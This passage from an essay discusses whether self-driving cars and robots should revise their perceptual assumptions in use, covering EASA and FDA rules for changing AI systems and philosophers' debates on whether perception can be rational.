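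The earlier results keep some value, because a small change usually leaves most behaviour as it was, but someone has to show this for each change. In the example of the 100,000 scenes, testing the revision only on scenes where the assumption had failed would make it look excellent, and the damage would appear only in a test on normal scenes.

Even if engineers treat a network and its update rule as one fixed program, it is hard to test thoroughly because its behaviour depends on everything it has processed since it started. With ten kinds of weather and lighting, there are 10^20 possible sequences of 20 conditions, and a harmful update might follow only some of them. Regularly resetting the network to its approved weights would help by shortening the history that matters, but tests would still have to cover what can go wrong between resets.

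Cars that adapted separately would also no longer be identical. After a crash, investigators would need the exact weights the car was using at the time. Koopman found no sign that Cruise had a methodical procedure for preserving crash evidence, including the vehicle's configuration, although its cars all ran software that engineers had released.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for machine learning. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA asks for evidence that an AI system performs its function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, the conditions its developers intend it for. This evidence includes robustness tests, performance monitoring and configuration control, which requires developers to keep a record of the version in use. An aircraft system that altered itself in flight would no longer match that record unless the approved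 design had included the change.

EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning in systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA intends to add reinforcement learning and generative AI later, and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation. Classifying a system by how it learns and how it works with people doesn't determine whether it may continue to learn in use.

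The FDA has a more specific procedure for medical devices that change after approval. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes its intended changes before the device goes on sale. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should list the modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. The manufacturer can then make the changes without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Some modifications still require a new submission.

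Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes these plans as particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve over time. The current guidance dates from August 2025 and contains recommendations but, as Knobbe Martens notes, creates no legally enforceable responsibilities.

For example, the maker of software that finds fractures on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require each new version to pass a test on images from both old and new scanners before any hospital uses it. If the test allows each version to be one percentage point less accurate than the one before, ten updates can reduce accuracy from 90% to 80%. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this.

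A similar plan could in principle cover changes that a device makes by itself. The manufacturer would have to specify in advance what the device may change, by how much, and which test it must pass first. This is feasible for correcting an image's brightness, but much harder for a network that adjusts thousands of parameters on unlabelled images, because the device has no correct answers to test the result against.

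### Engineers or the running system

Engineers can test a revision before it affects anyone. In the first example, they would expect about 10 errors in 1,000 labelled normal scenes under the old assumption and about 100 under the new one, so they would notice the increase. They can also combine data from a fleet, while a single car may encounter a rare failure only once. And they can add possibilities that the software could not previously represent.

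Repair by engineers depends on the right people learning what happened. NHTSA announced a consent order with Cruise because the company had submitted incomplete crash reports, two of which omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Engineers' repairs can also introduce a new false assumption across a whole fleet, whereas a car that adapted badly on its own would leave the others unchanged.

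The main argument for letting the running system make changes is speed. In Phoenix, the second Waymo car hit the pickup days before Waymo's engineers had a fix ready. Fog may clear, or ice on a sensor may melt, before an engineer sees the data.

One compromise is to let the system switch immediately between settings that engineers have already tested, and leave new assumptions to the engineers. A tracking filter with several motion models works this way, as does a car that lowers its speed limit when its predictions repeatedly fail. Engineers can also test the switching rule in advance. Such a rule could have slowed Uber's car in Tempe when its classification of the pedestrian kept changing.

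## Whether such revision counts as rational

A self-driving car may be safer if it slows down when its predictions keep failing, but it can do this without representing any reason to slow down. Whether revisions like this can be rational, and not merely useful, depends on what perception is. Philosophers disagree about that even for people, mainly because they disagree about whether a percept can be based on reasons.

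John Pollock wrote his rules for a program, and Nico Orlandi, a philosopher of perception, discusses neural networks. The other arguments are about people, so applying them to a robot or a tracking filter requires an inference.

### What sealing protects

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. In the 1980s, the philosopher Jerry Fodor took such cases as evidence that perception is largely unaffected by belief. He accepted that vision draws inferences from its own assumptions, but argued that a person's other beliefs can hardly influence them.

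Sealing perception off from beliefs makes some illusions permanent, but it keeps perception independent enough to test those beliefs. Lyons, in *Inferentialism and Cognitive Penetration of Perception*, describes the worry behind Fodor's view, which is that if expectations determined what people saw, perception would cut them off from the world and they could no longer use it to decide between their beliefs.

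A robot can gain the same benefit. Suppose its map gives an obstacle in a corridor a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a camera frame arrives that is 50 times as likely if an obstacle is there. The probability rises to about 5%. If the detector uses the map and outputs only its conclusion, it reports "empty" for this frame and for the next two like it. The rest of the program might then count these reports as three confirmations of the map. A sealed detector would output the factor of 50 each time, without using the map. Three independent frames would multiply the odds by 125,000 and make an obstacle more than 99% likely.

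An agent with sealed perception can still correct its beliefs. Pollock's rules leave the percept alone and change what the program concludes from it, much as a person who has measured the lines believes the measurement. But sealing also protects false assumptions from correction. In the room with the floor lamp, a robot with a sealed camera program could learn by touch that the patches were dents, and the camera program would still report bumps.

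### Percepts as conclusions

*The Rationality of Perception* (Siegel 2018) argues that experiences can themselves be rational or irrational. In its main example, Jill fears without good reason that Jack is angry, and the fear makes his face look angry to her. Siegel holds that this experience is the conclusion of a bad inference, and so gives Jill less reason than it normally would, or none, to believe that Jack is angry. If it gave her the usual amount of reason, an unfounded suspicion could become a well-supported belief simply by influencing what she saw. Siegel calls such an experience "hijacked", because Jill's prior outlook had too much weight in producing it and the evidence of Jack's face too little.

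This standard concerns how an experience arose, which is separate from whether it is accurate. Suppose two robots each assign a prior probability of 0.95 to light coming from above. Engineers got the first robot's figure by surveying thousands of rooms, while the second's is a typing error for 0.59. The robots give the same answers everywhere and are equally reliable. If Siegel's standard applies to them, the first robot's answers are well founded even when the floor lamp makes them wrong, and the second's are badly founded even when they are right. In later replies to critics, also titled *The Rationality of Perception*, Siegel cautions that many low-level processes psychologists call inference would not count as inference in her sense.

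Lyons thinks reliability explains Jill's case better. He holds that a belief's influence on perception is harmful when it makes the perceiver less reliable. Jill's belief does this, because she would see anger whether or not Jack was angry. Lyons contrasts her with a hiker who believes for no good reason that the woods are full of snakes. The belief helps the hiker see through camouflage and spot more real snakes, without increasing the number of false sightings. Lyons considers the resulting beliefs justified and argues that Siegel's account wrongly implies they are not. Siegel does allow that an outlook can direct attention without serving as a premise, and the hiker's belief may work this way.

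Lyons's standard has the advantage that engineers can measure it with tests. The origin of an assumption still matters when the robot goes somewhere new. If the 0.95 came from a survey of rooms, engineers have some idea of where it will hold, which they would not have if it came from a typing error.

### Correction in the long run

Andy Clark, who regards the brain as a machine for predicting its own inputs, agrees with Siegel that experiences can be rational or irrational, but thinks hijacking is much rarer. In one of his examples, someone expecting to see a creature called Dino mistakes a sabre-toothed cat in the fog for Dino, then sees it correctly when it roars. Clark considers the original mistake rational because the person remained open to correction. His main example of hijacking is psychosis, in which he believes expectations shut out new evidence for a long time.

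Tracking filters can fail by Clark's standard. The stationary tracker that discards surprising readings rejects exactly the evidence that could correct it.

Siegel replies that openness to correction is separate from the quality of a single inference. If someone concludes that guests left a party at midnight because they feared the snacks would give them sunburn, the inference is bad even if the person gives it up after a short conversation. She adds that fog may justify relying more on expectations, but this doesn't apply to Jill, who can see Jack's face clearly.

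A filter can have this kind of local fault while remaining open to correction. Suppose it predicts that an object is at 0 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and a sensor with the same standard deviation gives a reading of 4 metres. The best estimate is 2 metres. If the filter used a noise setting meant for fog, with a standard deviation of 3 metres, its estimate would be 0.4 metres, which gives the prediction too much weight in clear air. Further readings of 4 metres would correct the estimate, so the filter passes Clark's test, but it would need nine readings in total to reach the 2 metres that the right setting gives after one. That correction could come too late for a car that has only a few seconds to avoid a pedestrian.

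Siegel and Clark also disagree about whether an experience can strengthen the belief that helped produce it. Clark thinks it normally can, but Siegel answers that this depends on how the system keeps its records. Suppose a robot gives "I am moving slowly" a probability of 0.7, then receives a signal that is three times as likely at low speed. The probability rises to 0.875, and the perception program reports "slow". If the robot treats this report as new evidence of the same strength, the probability rises again to 0.95, even though only one signal has arrived.

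Siegel, following the philosopher Jonna Vance, calls this double-counting. The robot can avoid it by going back to the original 0.7 when it takes the report into account. It could also keep two records, one that the perception program updates from signals and one that the rest of the system updates from reports. Siegel notes that Clark can't easily use this second solution for people, because he thinks the boundary between perception and belief is blurred. Engineers can draw that boundary in software.

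### Peacocke's objection to inference

Christopher Peacocke agrees that experiences like Jill's are defective but denies that rational inference produces them. In his view, a mind infers because it takes some premises to support a conclusion, whereas the world initiates perception. He proposes a norm that a person should judge that something is so on the basis of an experience only if the experience is a genuine perception of that fact. The perception is genuine only if the fact itself helps to cause the experience.

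Background assumptions can still contribute to an experience. The assumption that light comes from above helps make a hollow surface look hollow, but Peacocke points out that the hollow also helps to cause that experience, by causing the pattern of shading.

Under a ceiling light, the bump-and-dent system meets this condition, because real bumps cause the shading it reports as bumps. Under the floor lamp it doesn't, because there are no bumps where it reports them. But the system runs the same steps in both rooms, so it can't use them to determine whether it is following the norm.

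Peacocke allows for honest mistakes, so someone fooled by a hologram of a book may have some justification if they were trying to follow the norm. Siegel objects that if trying means checking for illusions, hardly anyone tries, and if everyone counts as trying by default, so does Jill. Requiring such checks is more realistic for a robot, since engineers can make it touch a patch or test its innovations before it relies on a percept.

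Siegel also doubts that the fact must always help to cause the experience. A person may see something as toaster-shaped partly because they have recognised the room as a kitchen, and she thinks they can still perceive its shape. An object detector that uses the rest of the picture in this way will often be right, but it will sometimes report a toaster where there is a bread bin. Such mistakes make Peacocke's condition attractive.

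### What is left to revise if priors are only biases

*Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, by Orlandi, argues that Bayesian models do not show that vision is constructed from represented assumptions. A system can behave as Bayes' rule predicts without containing any statement like "light comes from above". For example, researchers have made Bayesian models of retinal cells in salamanders and rabbits, and Orlandi sees no reason to think those cells are reasoning.

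Orlandi accepts that a finished percept represents the world but describes a prior as a bias, a feature that makes a system more likely to move from one state to another. A connection between two groups of neurons can be a bias. Orlandi gives three reasons for treating priors as biases. They don't look like maps, pictures or sentences that could be true or false. Unlike beliefs, they aren't available to other parts of the mind. And they don't respond to reasoning, which is why illusions persist.

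Orlandi applies this view to neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. Those connections can be seen as biases, although Orlandi notes that researchers disagree about whether such networks contain representations.

If Orlandi is right, retraining a network can change its assumption about light, but the network contains no premise that it could test and reject. This would be true of the networks Han and colleagues trained, where a preference for light from above is spread across the weights. Orlandi's view is less convincing for the bump-and-dent system, which stores the number 0.95 where another part of the program can read, test and replace it. So whether an artificial agent can revise an assumption as a premise depends partly on how engineers built it.

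An agent could also acquire a premise about its own bias. A robot that compared its camera readings with its touch readings could store the statement "my camera program assumes that light comes from above" and use it to distrust the camera near a floor lamp. It would then have a belief that it could revise, even though the network's weights stayed the same.

Earlier experiments don't settle whether priors are biases or stored beliefs. Touch training shifts people's assumption about light, but that assumption could still be a bias, since Orlandi allows that changes in a person's surroundings can alter one. Written warnings had little effect on vision-language models, as one would expect of a bias, but poor counting could also explain that result.

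### Starting from different views

Anil Gupta proposes instead that an experience justifies a judgment only together with the view a person already holds, including their concepts and beliefs. Hochstein illustrates this in *Learning to Appreciate the Gray Areas* with a case from Thomas Kuhn. Seventeenth-century electricians saw chaff bounce or fall off electrified bodies, as their theory of electrical effluvia led them to expect. A modern observer of the same apparatus would see electrostatic repulsion. For Gupta, the same experience could make both judgments rational, given what each observer already believed.

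Berker (2011), in *Gupta's Gambit*, explains the difficulty this creates. People's views are justified partly by earlier perceptual judgments, and those judgments were justified only if the views behind them were. Gupta's solution is to compare what happens to different views under the same series of experiences. If v₀ is the starting view and ρ(v, e) is the result of rationally revising view v after experience e, then

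v₁ = ρ(v₀, e₁), v₂ = ρ(v₁, e₂), and so on.

A person is justified outright in believing a claim if every acceptable starting view comes to include it. For example, someone who thinks that medicine has tinted their eyes yellow will judge that a green-looking tie is blue. After an eye test and a conversation about the medicine, they should conclude that the tie is green, as a person without the odd belief would have thought from the start.

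Robots can converge in the same way. Suppose three robots start with probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0 that light comes from below. Each then touches three bright-topped patches with a sensor that is right 90% of the time, and the sensor reports a dent each time. The probabilities become 0.97, 0.999 and 0. The first two robots now agree, but no evidence can raise the third's probability above 0. Gupta excludes starting views that are "rigid", meaning that no experience could change their basic account of the self and the world. The third robot's view is rigid if the direction of the light counts as basic.

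Convergence doesn't guarantee truth, though. If someone had wired the touch sensors backwards, the first two robots would converge just as quickly on the wrong light direction, because both rely on the sensors. Gupta could answer that some acceptable starting view would include doubt about the sensors, but then agreement would take more evidence.

### Berker's criticisms

Berker admires the proposal but doubts that it achieves its aims. Gupta presents it as a form of empiricism, in which experience is the main authority. Berker points out that reason, not experience, has to determine what an experience supports under a given view and which revision of a view is rational. The robots are in a similar position, since their engineers chose Bayes' rule and the 90% figure before the first touch.

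He also argues that Gupta's account doesn't explain where justification first comes from. Each chain of revisions shows only that if the starting view was justified, the final view is too. Even if a thousand starting views lead to the same belief, the belief is justified only if at least one of those views was justified. For a machine, that first justification might come from the people who tested its starting assumptions, but then the machine would not have justified its beliefs by itself.

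Berker's last worry is that convergence may almost never happen. He imagines people who believe they are brains in vats receiving false experiences, unless they smell lavender, which the vat can't simulate. This view isn't rigid, because the smell of lavender could overturn it. But people who never smell lavender would keep it for life, so their experiences would never make all acceptable views converge on an ordinary external world.

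A machine could have a more mundane version of the same problem. Suppose its software treats the camera as faultless unless a particular error code appears. If dirt on the lens never triggers that code, the assumption is permanent in practice, even though the software could in principle revise it. A guarantee that an agent can revise an assumption is therefore of little use unless someone also checks that realistic failures would make it do so.

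Hochstein also objects to the sharp line that Gupta's theory requires between experience, which has no content of its own, and judgment, which does. Hochstein suggests that content may come in degrees, since neurons that detect edges already encode some information about the world. Artificial neural networks raise the same difficulty, because their layers lead gradually from pixels to labels, with no obvious point where experience stops and judgment starts.

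### Checking perception with perception

One objection to self-revising perceivers is that they can check their perception only by perceiving. In the worst case, this check is worthless. Suppose the bump-and-dent system starts as if it had seen 20 scenes, 19 of them lit from above, and counts each of its verdicts as another observation of light from above. After 100 patches, it would have 119 such observations out of 120, and its confidence would rise from 0.95 to 0.99. It would have learned nothing, because each verdict only repeats the assumption. The entropy step in test-time adaptation has much the same effect when the network's answers are wrong.

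But some checks can produce evidence against the assumption they start from. For example, if a tracker assumes its target is stationary and the target moves, its innovations (the differences between measured and predicted values) can count against that assumption. A check is useful if it would probably have given a different result had the assumption been true.

An agent can also use a sense that relies on different assumptions, such as touch in the room with the floor lamp. This reply fails if both senses share the fault, as the frozen vanes did near Perpignan. It also can't justify perception as a whole, because comparing sensors wouldn't reveal an error that affected all of them consistently. People face that problem too. The problem is a reason to avoid claiming certainty, but not to ignore a particular disagreement between a camera and a hand.

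### Who examines the rule

Another objection is that a system needs a rule for revising its assumptions, and if nobody has examined that rule, the revisions may be no better founded than the assumptions they replace. Adding a second rule to examine the first doesn't solve this, since the second rule would also need examining.

One reply is that reasoning has to stop somewhere for everyone. Lewis Carroll made a version of this point in an 1895 story. A tortoise accepts some premises but refuses to draw the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that it follows. The tortoise then asks for another premise to support that step, and so on without end. At some point a reasoner has to follow a rule without a further premise to support it. Berker makes a related remark about philosophers who think experience could lead us to revise even logic. They would still need rules for revising beliefs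 in the light of experience, and experience could not test those rules in the same way.

This shows that an agent can have an unexamined rule without being irrational, though some such rules may still do harm. The filter that tracked a parked car assumed a 2% chance that the car had just switched between parked and driving. Lowering that to 0.5% would raise the probability of "parked" after the 2-metre reading only from 0.75 to 0.79. Leaving "driving off" out of the filter's list of models would do far more harm, so designers can concentrate on the fixed choices that later evidence can't correct.

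Engineers can also examine a machine's rule from outside by testing it on cases where they know the answer. While doing so, they take their own standards for a good test for granted. Other people can question those standards, which makes a shared mistake less likely but still possible.

### Whether an algorithm can respond to reasons

Suppose a robot feels three dents and revises its estimate of the light exactly as Bayes' rule requires. A critic could still deny that it responded to a reason, because a fixed algorithm turned three signals into a number and would have done the same whatever the signals meant. On this view, the engineers who chose the algorithm did the reasoning.

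Several of the arguments about people support the critic. Paul Boghossian, whom Siegel quotes, describes reasoning as a mental action in which a person is aware, or can become aware, of why they move from some beliefs to others. A program can record its reasons, as OSCAR does, but recording them is not obviously the same as being aware of them. Orlandi's example of retinal cells shows that something can behave as if it were testing hypotheses without doing so.

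Siegel rejects Boghossian's requirement. In her example, a customer at a post office is struck by the thought that the clerk is kind. The thought is a response to the clerk's tone of voice and way of handling packages, but the customer isn't aware of this. Siegel considers this an inference that can be good or bad. If she is right, a machine's lack of awareness of its reasons would not by itself prevent it from inferring.

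A defender of the robot could add that people's brains may also work by fixed procedures. If following a fixed procedure ruled out responding to reasons, people might not respond to reasons either. On this view, the test should be whether the right considerations affect a system's conclusions in the right way. OSCAR and Tent are both algorithms, but OSCAR withdrew and restored its conclusion as its information about the light changed, while Tent makes a network more certain of its answer regardless of whether that answer is correct.

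The philosopher Peter Railton draws a similar distinction in animals. A rat that has learned a route through a maze by reward alone will keep going to the same spot after someone moves the cheese. But rats that escape from a maze can run across the top to the cheese by a route they have never used. Railton takes this as a sign that they infer the route from a mental map. Siegel agrees that such flexible use of information differs from a habit formed by reward.

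But Railton thinks a rational agent needs more than a map or model. It must also be able to act with the aim of figuring something out, like a person who looks at a puddle to work out whether she can jump it. If a goal stored in a program can count as an intention, a robot comes close to this when it touches a patch because the result will reveal where the light is. Siegel accepts that such an intention would be sufficient but doubts that it is necessary, since the customer at the post office wasn't trying to find out anything about the clerk. She concedes that without the intention, something else has to explain why using a model reflects well or badly on the agent.
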